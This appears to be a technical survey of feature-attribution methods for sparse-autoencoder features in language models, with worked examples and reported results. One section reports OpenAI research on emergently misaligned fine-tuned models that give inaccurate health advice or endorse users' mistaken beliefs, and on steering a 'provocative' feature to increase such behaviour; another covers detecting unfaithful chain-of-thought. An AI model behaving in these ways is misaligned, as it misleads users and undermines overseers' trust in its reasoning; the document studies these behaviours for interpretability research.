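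Relevance propagation still uses a single backward pass but changes how it handles the nonlinear parts of the model. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the inner parts of language models. For example, many models use neurons that compute $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. In a common version, an input of 1 gives an output of 0.84 and a slope of 1.08. The gradient therefore predicts that setting the input to zero would lower the output by 1.08, when the actual drop is 0.84. RelP treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant, so it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, 0.84, and predicts this drop exactly.

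RelP also treats the attention weights and the number the model divides by when rescaling a vector as constants. Where the model multiplies two computed quantities, RelP halves the score. The plain gradient assigns the whole product to each factor, which is why the scores for "not" and "good" added up to 4.0 for an activation of 1.5.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared these estimates with exact interventions on a task in which the model must name the person who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for the plain gradient and 0.956 for RelP. They also used RelP to select SAE features that Pythia-70M uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. The selected features were about as faithful as those chosen with integrated gradients, which requires more computation.

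### Activity, sensitivity and contribution

The first-order formula multiplies two numbers that answer different questions. The activation $f_{j,t}$ measures how active the feature is, and $g_t \cdot d_j$ measures how sensitive the output is to it. Their product, with a baseline of zero, estimates how much the feature contributed to this output. Three invented features from the film review show how the numbers can diverge:

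| Feature label | Activity | Sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| vocabulary of film reviews | 8.0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| praise | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| sarcasm | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

A tool that lists the most active features would put film vocabulary first, although it barely affected the answer. Ranking by the size of the sensitivity would put "sarcasm" first. Steering with that feature might well change the answer, but it was inactive, so it did not contribute to this answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) draw the same distinction in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They recommend the gradient for finding features that could best produce a given text, and attribution for finding those that did produce it. They therefore prefer to compute attribution on text that the model generated.

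Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating one feature barely changed this probability. Ablating another raised it to 0.403, although the second ablation altered the activations only a quarter as much. They chose the example after seeing their results, so it shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are.

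*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested on a larger scale how a feature's activity differs from its contribution to the output. Its method, GradSAE, multiplies each feature's activation by its gradient, averages the result over the prompt's tokens, and keeps only the features with positive scores. The researchers applied it to a layer 9 SAE with 131,000 features, using questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B Instruct had answered correctly. They then set the highest-ranked features to zero at every position and counted how often the model still gave exactly the right answer.

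| Features removed | Ranked by activation | Ranked by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| about 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Removing the same numbers of low-ranked features left at least 98% of answers correct under either ranking. The gap between the rankings was wider in later layers. At layer 31, removing the top features by activation left 69.5% of answers correct, compared with 6.5% for GradSAE. The gap was narrower in a Llama 3 model, where the figures were 65.7% and 48.6%.

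Only 18% of the top features by activation were also top features by GradSAE, which ranks features by their contribution to the output. When Shu and colleagues compared different questions about the same passage, the top features overlapped by 90% when ranked by activation and 50% when ranked by GradSAE. The activation ranking mostly reflects the passage, while the GradSAE ranking changes more with the question. Explanations that list the most active features would therefore be nearly the same for different answers.

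This test sets features to zero, which is also the intervention that GradSAE's score approximates, so GradSAE should do well on it. The result is still informative because the score approximates the effect of removing one feature at one position, while the test removes many at once. In a second test, Shu and colleagues replaced the top features with those from another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer that question instead. It did in at most 8.0% of cases with GradSAE and 4.6% with the activation ranking, so features that are necessary for an answer may not be enough to produce it elsewhere.

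### OpenAI's study of misaligned completions

Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI used attribution to investigate emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaves in unrelated areas. An earlier method compares a model before and after fine-tuning, then steers with the features whose activations changed most. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applies this method to an SAE with 2 million features from the GPT-4o base model. The method requires two closely related models, and the features that change most may not cause the behaviour.

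The attribution method needs only one. The researchers take a prompt to which the model sometimes responds badly and sometimes well, and collect one completion of each kind. For each completion, they estimate the effect of moving feature $j$ to its average value at position $t$:

$$\delta_{j,t} = (g_t \cdot d_j)\,\big((h_t - \bar h) \cdot d_j\big)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the completion's log-probability and $\bar h$ is the average activation vector over a large set of prompts. They average $\delta_{j,t}$ over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the result for the good completion from the result for the bad one, and average the differences over all pairs. The subtraction reduces the scores of features that support both completions equally, such as features that represent the topic.

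The first case used 35 pairs of completions and a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The researchers took the 100 features with the largest attribution differences and looked up the vocabulary tokens closest to each feature's direction. These included "outrage" for the first feature, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth. The second case used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

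In each case, the researchers steered with every feature on the attribution list, suppressing it in the misaligned model or adding it to a separate, well-behaved one. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. In the emergent misalignment case, GPT-5 graded the results. In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behaviour, and its features had a larger average effect.

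This supports using attribution to find features worth testing. However, the attribution list compares good and bad completions from one model, whereas the activation list compares two models, so part of the advantage may come from the paired completions rather than the attribution formula. The study does not report a list based on activation differences between the same paired completions, which would separate these two effects.

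The same feature came first in both attribution lists. Of the features in either list, it also steered a well-behaved model most strongly towards each behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Its top-activating passages were political argument and emotionally charged commentary, and its direction favoured tokens such as "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". Steering with it made the model write aggressive and incendiary text, and the researchers named it "provocative". A label based only on the activating passages would have been about politics and would not have shown that the feature could lead a model to endorse a user's mistaken beliefs.

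Steering shows that the "provocative" feature can produce both behaviours, but the evidence that it contributed to the original completions is a first-order estimate. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that this estimate is poor when the gradient falls on a plateau. Their score uses the log-probability, which is nearly flat wherever the model was already almost certain of the next token, so it gives little weight to those parts of a completion. Ablating each of the top 100 features would check the estimate directly and take only 100 extra passes per completion.

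Their formula also leaves out the SAE's encoder and activation function, so it measures how far the activation vector extends along the feature's direction rather than the activation the SAE computes. In the earlier four-feature example, the vector $(2.0,\ 0.9,\ 0.2)$ has a dot product of −1.04 with the direction $(-0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)$, and the SAE sets that feature to zero. If $\bar h$ is zero and $g_t \cdot d_j$ is 0.5, the formula still gives the feature a score of −0.52. Most of the dot product comes from the first feature, whose direction overlaps with this one. A high score therefore identifies a direction that mattered, but a researcher must check separately whether the SAE's feature was active.

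Averaging over tokens helps this study by reducing noise from the choice of words in any one prompt, but it also removes the information about which token mattered. An explanation that links "superb" to "praise" and "praise" to "positive" requires the separate values of $\delta_{j,t}$, so that the activation traced back to the input comes from the position where the feature contributed. If a feature supports the answer at one position and opposes it at another, the two effects can also cancel in the average.

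### Learning a ranking from interventions

Instead of estimating each feature's effect separately, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a ranking of all the features. Each feature at each token position has an adjustable score $s_j$. At every training step the method draws a random number $k$, the budget of features to keep, and gives each feature a weight

$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_j + c_k)}}$$

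with the constant $c_k$ chosen so that the weights add up to $k$. A weight of 1 leaves the feature as the model computes it. A weight of 0 replaces its activation with the value from a contrasting prompt that has a different answer, and weights in between mix the two. The method then adjusts the scores to favour the original answer over the contrasting one. Because the budget keeps changing, a single ranking has to work for small and large sets of features, with each set nested inside the next like a Matryoshka doll.

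After one step of plain gradient descent from equal scores, the expected ranking is the same as that of integrated gradients with more weight on the middle of the path. Further training takes into account which other features remain in place. The trained scores cannot be complete, because adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, so the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to them.

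Arora and colleagues tested the method on SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, with four tasks on subject–verb agreement and four on arithmetic. They kept the highest-ranked features, replaced the rest, and measured the difference between the logits of the two answers as a fraction of its value in the full model. Their main measure, CPR, averages this fraction over sets of different sizes. A second measure, compactness, averages how often the original answer still beats the contrasting one, and gives small sets more weight. These are the averages over the eight tasks:

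| Ranking method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | 1.13 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Matryoshka, all budgets equally likely | 5.83 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka, small budgets more likely | 3.73 | 0.58 |

The large lead in CPR is weaker evidence for faithfulness than it looks. Features that reproduced the model's behaviour exactly would score 1 at every size. A score of 5.83 means that the selected features favour the original answer several times more strongly than the whole model does, which can happen if the ranking leaves out features that worked against that answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit, which is partly why they introduced compactness. On compactness, integrated gradients does better than the standard version and almost as well as the version trained on smaller budgets. The learned ranking also applies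 to a whole set of prompt pairs, so it describes how the model performs a task, not why it gave one particular answer.

They also tested relevance propagation (RelP) by ranking attention heads and MLP blocks instead of SAE features. RelP had an average CPR of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the plain gradient and 1.30 for integrated gradients with ten steps. RelP again did better than the gradient, but it fell short of integrated gradients, which it had matched in the experiment on Pythia-70M.

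### What a feature's weights add

A contribution score gives the size of an effect without showing how the effect reached the output. The weight-based account of Liu and Deng helps with this, because it compares a feature's direction with the parts of the model that read from the residual stream. Leaving aside the rescaling before the last step, the feature's direct effect on every token in the vocabulary is

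$$u_j = d_j W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. One feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B favours "positive", "favorable" and "triumphant". If a feature like this contributed to the answer "positive", it could have done so directly, without any help from later layers.

Most features do not have such a clear direct effect. By Liu and Deng's criteria, on average 24% of the features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B favour a coherent group of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rises from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last. These figures depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one chosen layer, so the trend across layers is more informative than the percentages.

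The same approach gives a formula for how a feature could redirect attention. An attention head multiplies the vector at the position doing the attending by a matrix $W_Q$, and the vector at the position receiving attention by a matrix $W_K$. The attention score between feature $i$ at the first position and feature $j$ at the second is then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(d_i W_Q) \cdot (d_j W_K)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

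where $n$ is the number of dimensions the head uses. A feature active at "superb" might affect the answer mainly by making later positions attend to that word.

These calculations use no prompt, so they describe what a feature can do, not how much it did in a particular case. They can still help a researcher choose an attribution method. For example, RelP holds the attention weights fixed, so if a feature's weights suggest that it works mainly by redirecting attention, a RelP score near zero is not evidence that the feature had no effect. The researcher would need to ablate the feature to find out.

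## Linking tokens, features and output in one explanation

To explain how "superb" led to "positive" through the "praise" feature, a researcher has to combine token-to-feature and feature-to-output attribution. The chain rule of calculus gives the method: multiply the two for each feature and add up the products. For token $i$ and output score $F$,

$$\Phi_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial f_j}\, R_{ij}$$

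The slope $\partial F / \partial f_j$ is the feature's importance, and $R_{ij}$ is the token's score for that feature, computed as gradient times (input minus baseline). The sum runs over all features at all positions. This sum equals the token's ordinary gradient score for the output only after adding a term for the reconstruction error, because tokens also affect the output through that error.

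### Two features that cancel

Suppose $F$ is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative", and two features, "praise" and "exaggeration", are active on the token "superb". In this invented model, one more unit of "praise" raises $F$ by 0.6, and one more unit of "exaggeration" lowers it by 0.9 because gushing reviews are often sarcastic.

| Token | Through "praise" | Through "exaggeration" | Total |
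|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.90 | 1.0 × (−0.9) = −0.90 | 0 |
| "but" | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| "acting" | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Sum | 1.20 | −0.90 | 0.30 |

"Superb" supplies 75% of the activation of "praise" and all of the activation of "exaggeration", but its total attribution is zero. A tool that showed only totals would highlight "but" instead.

The zero is correct as a net effect, since deleting "superb" from this linear example would leave the score at 0.30. But a reader would probably take it to mean that the model ignored the word. The separate scores show that the word had two large effects in opposite directions. A researcher can also use them, but not the total, to predict that deleting "superb" should lower the score by 0.9 after "exaggeration" is ablated. It is therefore better to keep the full table of tokens and features and add up its rows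 only for display. Real models give another reason to keep it, since effects that cancel for a small change to a word may not cancel when the word is deleted.

The formula is easy to misapply because "importance" can also mean a feature's contribution, which is its activation times the slope. In the example, the contributions are 1.2 and −0.9. If a researcher uses them in place of the slopes, the activation counts twice. "Superb" then scores 1.5 × 1.2 − 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9 instead of zero, and the three words add up to 1.5 instead of 0.3. A researcher who uses contributions should multiply each one by the token's share of the feature's activation, which gives "superb" 75% of 1.2 through "praise". Even correct arithmetic does not show that the word acted through the named feature instead of something correlated with it.

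### A clinical application

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, used this kind of sum to explain diagnoses. They converted patient records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) into text, with one short sentence for each measurement or test result. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a model that reads a whole text at once, to classify the patients. It separated controls from people with mild cognitive impairment (labelled "Alzheimer's" as a shorthand) with 72% accuracy.

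The researchers applied six attribution methods to layer 22, the model's last, both with and without an SAE:

- the raw activation
- gradient times activation
- integrated gradients
- conductance, which passes integrated gradients through the units of a layer
- gradient SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients over noisy baselines
- ablation of each unit in turn

They pass the SAE feature scores back to the input with the chain-rule sum, but use an attribution score in place of the slope. With a method such as gradient times activation, the activation therefore counts twice. Their appendix also describes a version that sends the scores through the SAE's decoder instead of its encoder, which distributes a feature's score according to what the feature writes to the model rather than what activates it.

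Since the six methods often disagreed, Mamalakis and colleagues trained another network, the Transformer Explanation Optimizer, to produce a single set of scores. Its target is a weighted average of the six. They graded the results on three measures. Relative input stability (RIS) compares the change in the scores $\phi$ with the change in the input, over slightly altered inputs $x'$ that keep the same predicted class:

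$$\text{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \,/\, \lVert \phi(x) \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert \,/\, \lVert x \rVert}$$

Relative output stability (ROS) uses the change in the model's output as the denominator. Low values of both measures mean the explanations are stable. Sparseness is the Gini index of the scores' absolute values, which is 0 when all inputs score the same and close to 1 when one input has the entire score. The researchers treat high sparseness as better. The table shows their results for the two-class ADNI task, with the "Alzheimer's" group before the slash and controls after it.

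| Explanation | RIS (lower is better) | ROS (lower is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 5.61 / 5.62 | 16.93 / 16.93 | 0.33 / 0.25 |
| Gradient times activation, with SAE | 5.63 / 5.62 | 16.93 / 16.93 | 0.20 / 0.17 |
| Optimiser | 5.05 / 5.07 | 16.35 / 16.38 | 0.42 / 0.42 |
| Optimiser, with SAE | 1.62 / 1.00 | 12.93 / 12.30 | 0.27 / 0.27 |

The SAE made the optimiser's scores much more stable but less sparse. At one point Mamalakis and colleagues write that the SAE increases sparseness in two-class tasks, which contradicts these figures. The stability of gradient times activation barely changed, and raw activations became less stable, with RIS in the "Alzheimer's" group rising from 14.3 to 21.3. A variant of the optimiser with an SAE and a geometric constraint recovered most of the sparseness, at 0.40 and 0.41, but lost the gain in RIS.

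The optimiser's published loss function does not match these aims:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\text{RIS}} + \frac{\lambda_2}{\text{ROS}} + \lambda_3\,\text{sparseness} + \lambda_4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{similarity}}$$

Training minimises the loss, and $1/\text{RIS}$ falls as RIS rises. As written, the formula favours unstable and diffuse scores. RIS fell anyway, so either the code differs from the formula or the stability has another source, such as the similarity term, which has half the total weight. Even with the signs corrected, the optimiser would be training on the same measures that the researchers use to evaluate it.

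### Why stable or agreed scores can be wrong

An explainer that gave every patient the same scores would have an RIS of zero, the best possible value, without using any patient information. Its explanations could still look sensible here, because every ADNI text lists the same items in the same order, so a fixed highlight on the memory test would always fall on a relevant passage. None of the three measures compares the scores with what happens when someone removes the highlighted text.

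Results on a second dataset also show that stability is a weak indicator of an explanation's quality. Without further training, ModernBERT was right about 55% of the time on two-class data from BrainLat, a Latin American study. The optimiser's scores with the SAE were more stable there than on ADNI, with RIS at 0.68 and 0.47. A poor classifier can be explained faithfully, but a doctor could not take stable highlights as a sign that the model had found something medically useful.

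Agreement between methods is weak evidence when the methods share an assumption. On the flat part of the S-shaped curve in the previous section, several methods that rely on the slope at the input would all give a figure that is far too small, and averaging them would preserve the error. Methods can also disagree. Two versions of the optimiser produced different lists of the most informative inputs for the "Alzheimer's" group. One listed a questionnaire on daily activities, a word-learning test and a test of naming animals. The version with the geometric constraint listed a reading test, the same questionnaire and demographic details. The stability figures don't show which list is closer to what the model used.

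The researchers also tested the plausibility of the highlights by giving the highlighted text to ChatGPT 5.1 and asking it to identify the patients' condition. In the three-class task, it succeeded with both SAE versions and failed with the version that had no SAE. This suggests that the SAE versions' highlights looked more medically meaningful. However, the files ChatGPT received also contained each patient's full text, so it did not have to rely on the highlights.

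Testing faithfulness requires an intervention. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes SAE feature interpretation as still largely correlational and compares attribution scores with the effects of ablation and steering.

### Attribution graphs

The clinical framework combines features from one layer into one score per token. An attribution graph covers all layers and keeps the paths separate. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used version, developed at Anthropic, that explains one output token for one prompt.

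The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model built from the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

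A replacement model that matches the original on only half of the prompts is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the researchers adapt it to each prompt. They fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run, and add back the exact error the transcoder made at each position and layer. This *local replacement model* reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. The exact match isn't evidence that the transcoder is good, because even a badly trained one would match once its errors were added back.

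The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, errors and output logits. With attention and rescaling fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all direct routes between the two, including routes through attention. Apart from constants, the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold, so a small change near the threshold can add a feature to the graph or remove one. Error nodes have no incoming edges. When a path leads back to one, the explanation stops there.

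To measure influence along longer paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In the earlier example, the edges into the output are 1.2 from "praise" and −0.9 from "exaggeration", which become 0.57 and 0.43. "Superb" provides 75% of the first feature's input and all of the second's, so its influence is 0.57 × 0.75 + 0.43 × 1, or 0.86, compared with zero in the signed sum. Absolute values prevent cancellation, but they also remove the sign, so a reader has to check the original edges to see whether a node supported or opposed the answer.

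A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. They report that pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Completeness measures the share of input to the important nodes that comes from sources other than errors, and pruned nodes count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, light pruning kept 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87, and the default kept 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70.

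The researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes". For example, three features might respond to "digital" in different contexts, but an acronym only depends on the word beginning with D. They generally group features whose effects have the same sign, so that a group doesn't hide effects that cancel out. But the grouping and the labels are human judgements. For addition, the researchers could check their labels by plotting a feature's activity on every pair of two-digit numbers, and they found that they had mislabelled many features when working from example texts alone.

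### What the graphs miss

As with DePass, fixing the attention weights leaves out why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". This is accurate but nearly useless, because the model's recognition of 1945 as correct affected the output through attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by explaining attention weights through interactions between features and adding those interactions to the graph.

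Graphs also show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer about an unfamiliar person, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph omits those inactive features by default. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

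The error nodes can be the largest part of the explanation. In one example, a model refused a disguised request to write malware. Almost all the graph's nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal began. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes another set of graphs in which removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model, which means the interpretable nodes depended on the error nodes.

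### Checking a graph against the original model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) treat an attribution graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. In their introductory example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas. These features, together with features for "capital", lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to the answer.

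Several interventions support the longer path. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is strong evidence because it produced the specific new answer expected from the graph, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to do.

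Other checks are less demanding. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole supernode at once, often to the negative of its original value, and check whether the effect is in the predicted direction. They try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Within the chosen range, they hold activations at their altered values, so direct effects on features there are certain to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the validation is trivial and give most weight to changes in the model's output. The interventions also keep the original attention weights, so they cannot reveal effects that the graph missed because those effects went through attention.

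An addition example shows how coarse the agreement between predicted and actual answers can be. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as expected if the model had added 9 to itself in the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first on the activation of the second. They also tested the local replacement model as a whole by making the same change in it and in the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew substantially over further layers,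 so short paths in a graph deserve more confidence than long ones.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and say that even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal, but it is useful because clear case studies alone can make the method seem more reliable than it is. It measures how often the researchers felt they had learned something, which may differ from how often the graphs were right.

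Later work has extended the method to longer texts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs from features averaged over whole turns of a conversation. These graphs are more compact but less precise about individual words. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, use graphs to check the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They trace only a few informative tokens in each sentence, compare the structure of these graphs with the structure of the written reasoning, and treat a large mismatch as a sign that the reasoning is unfaithful. Their detector outperformed earlier ones on four datasets. However, a mismatch could also arise because the graph is wrong, so the method is better suited to flagging reasoning for review than to proving it unfaithful.

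### Tracing an answer to the training data

The methods so far explain an answer using words in the prompt. Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, instead ask which training examples led to the answer, and which words in those examples were responsible. They start from influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test question would change if one training example had slightly more weight:

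$$I = -\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

The vectors $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_{\text{train}}$ are the gradients of the loss on each example with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Earlier work divided $I$ among the tokens of the training example by splitting the loss into one term per token. Yu and colleagues object that this treats tokens as independent when words in a text are strongly correlated, so one token's score can include its neighbours' effects.

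They divide the influence among SAE features instead. They insert an SAE at a middle layer and calculate influence using only the parameters after it. If $r_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ on the training example, its share is

$$I_j = -\,r_j\,\frac{\partial}{\partial r_j}\left(g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}\right)$$

Each feature's share is again its activation times a slope, here the slope of the influence, so the estimate can fail in the same way. One backward pass gives the shares of all features. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, this cut the time for each pair of training and test examples from about 40 seconds to 2.2 seconds. To save more time, the researchers consider only the 1–10% of training examples whose gradients are most similar to that of the test question.

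They tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B after fine-tuning them on multiple-choice questions. For each test question, they ranked the features by their average influence over the selected training examples. The necessity test sets the top features to zero and measures how often the answer changes. The sufficiency test keeps only the top features and measures how often the model still gives the right answer. In both tests, ranking by influence did better than ranking by activation or by how often a feature is active, and better than choosing features at random. With an SAE at layer 10 of the Llama model, removing 10 features changed 38% of the answers on a set of science questions, and removing 100 changed 96%.

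These tests show that the selected features matter when the model answers the question, but not that the selected training examples taught the model to answer it. Showing that would require retraining the model without those examples, and Yu and colleagues say that their scores are not estimates of exact retraining. The comparison also leaves out feature-to-output attribution, which would rank the features from the test question alone. If that ranking did equally well, the tests would provide no evidence for the link to the training data.

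The method also assumes that SAE features are approximately independent. Yu and colleagues report that 98.7% of feature pairs in an SAE with 16,384 features had a correlation below 0.1, compared with 64.9% of pairs for text embeddings. That SAE has about 134 million pairs, so roughly 1.8 million did not fall below 0.1. For their experiments on science questions, they chose a smaller SAE with 2,048 features, which made the influence calculations feasible and the highlighted text readable, but only 75.4% of its pairs fell below 0.1. Low correlation between pairs is also a weaker condition than independence, and they acknowledge that it does not guarantee that features have separate meanings or causal roles.

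The last step, from features to words, is the least reliable. The researchers colour each training token according to the activation of the most influential feature at its position, multiplied by that feature's influence. In one example, the test question asks which object can conduct electricity, and the most influential training question asks what flows when two electrical conductors touch. The highlights fall on "electrical conductor", "flow" and "power". The researchers interpret this as a shared physical mechanism, but a shared phrase could produce the same highlights. The colours also show where a feature is active rather than which words activated it. In the DePass example, this kind of heatmap would have coloured "environmental", although DePass traced the activation there to "climate". Applying token-to-feature attribution to the training example would address this, but would require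 a further calculation for each influential feature.

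## Errors from feature selection, reconstruction and the choice of dictionary

In the film review example, an explanation can include "praise" only if the SAE has a feature for praise and that feature is active. This depends partly on how researchers trained the SAE, so two SAEs for the same model can give different explanations of the same answer. The reconstruction error, which has no label, also affects the answer.

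### How a small change swaps the active features

A TopK SAE keeps only the features with the $k$ largest encoder values active. A feature can therefore switch off when other features' values rise, even if its own value has not changed.

Suppose an SAE has four features with orthogonal directions, its encoder uses the same directions, and $k = 2$. Ablating a feature at an earlier layer lowers one score by 0.10 and raises another by 0.08.

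| Feature | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Activation after | Activation predicted by an attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film vocabulary | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| praise | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| emphasis | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 | 0 |
| sarcasm | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the ablation, "emphasis" exceeds "praise" by 0.03 and replaces it in the list of active features, although the activation vector extends just as far in the "praise" direction as before.

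An attribution graph misses the swap because it includes only the features that were active on the original input. It predicts only the small fall in "film vocabulary". The relative error, which is the length of the prediction's error divided by the length of the true change in activations, is 0.998, compared with 1 for a prediction of no change.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026), Karl Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs. Each pair covers two neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model, and each SAE keeps 16 or 32 of its 32,768 features active at each position. Setting one active feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases, and reducing its activation by a tenth did so in 19–25%.

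These swaps are common because some inactive feature is usually just below the cutoff. Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its score must move, with all other scores fixed, before the feature switches on or off. If $p_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\theta_k$ is the $k$th largest score, then

$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \max(\theta_{k+1},\,0) & \text{if feature } j \text{ is active} \\ p_j - \max(\theta_k,\,0) & \text{if it is inactive} \end{cases}$$

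In the example, "praise" has a margin of 0.05 and "emphasis" −0.05, so a rise of 0.08 is enough to switch "emphasis" on. When features switched on or off in the public SAEs, their activations typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as their scores. On average, these features accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. They were also weak, since the cutoff was 6–15% of the largest score at the same position. An explanation that names only the few strongest features is therefore less prone to this error than a full graph.

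The selection rule matters a great deal. Under ReLU, a feature's activation rises smoothly from zero. In a ReLU pair that Li tested, ablating a feature moved at least one other feature across zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed made up only 5% of the change. JumpReLU should fall in between, because a feature that crosses its threshold jumps from zero to the threshold value but does not push another feature out. None of the SAEs in Li's comparison uses JumpReLU.

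### Selecting the features again

Li's correction, the margin graph, predicts the change in every feature's score, including the inactive ones, and then applies the TopK rule again. If $f$ holds the original activations, $p$ the original scores and $\widehat{\Delta p}$ the predicted changes, the two predictions are

$$\hat f_{\text{attribution}} = f + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat f_{\text{margin}} = \text{TopK}\big(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\big)$$

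where $P$ keeps the features that were active before the intervention and sets the rest to zero. In the four-feature example, the margin graph gives exactly the right activations. Li proves that this holds whenever the layer between the two SAEs responds linearly to the intervention. Real layers do not, but the correction still removes most of the error. These are the median relative errors after zeroing one feature:

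| SAE pair | Attribution graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated training text), layers 3 and 4 | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| The same model and layers, with ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

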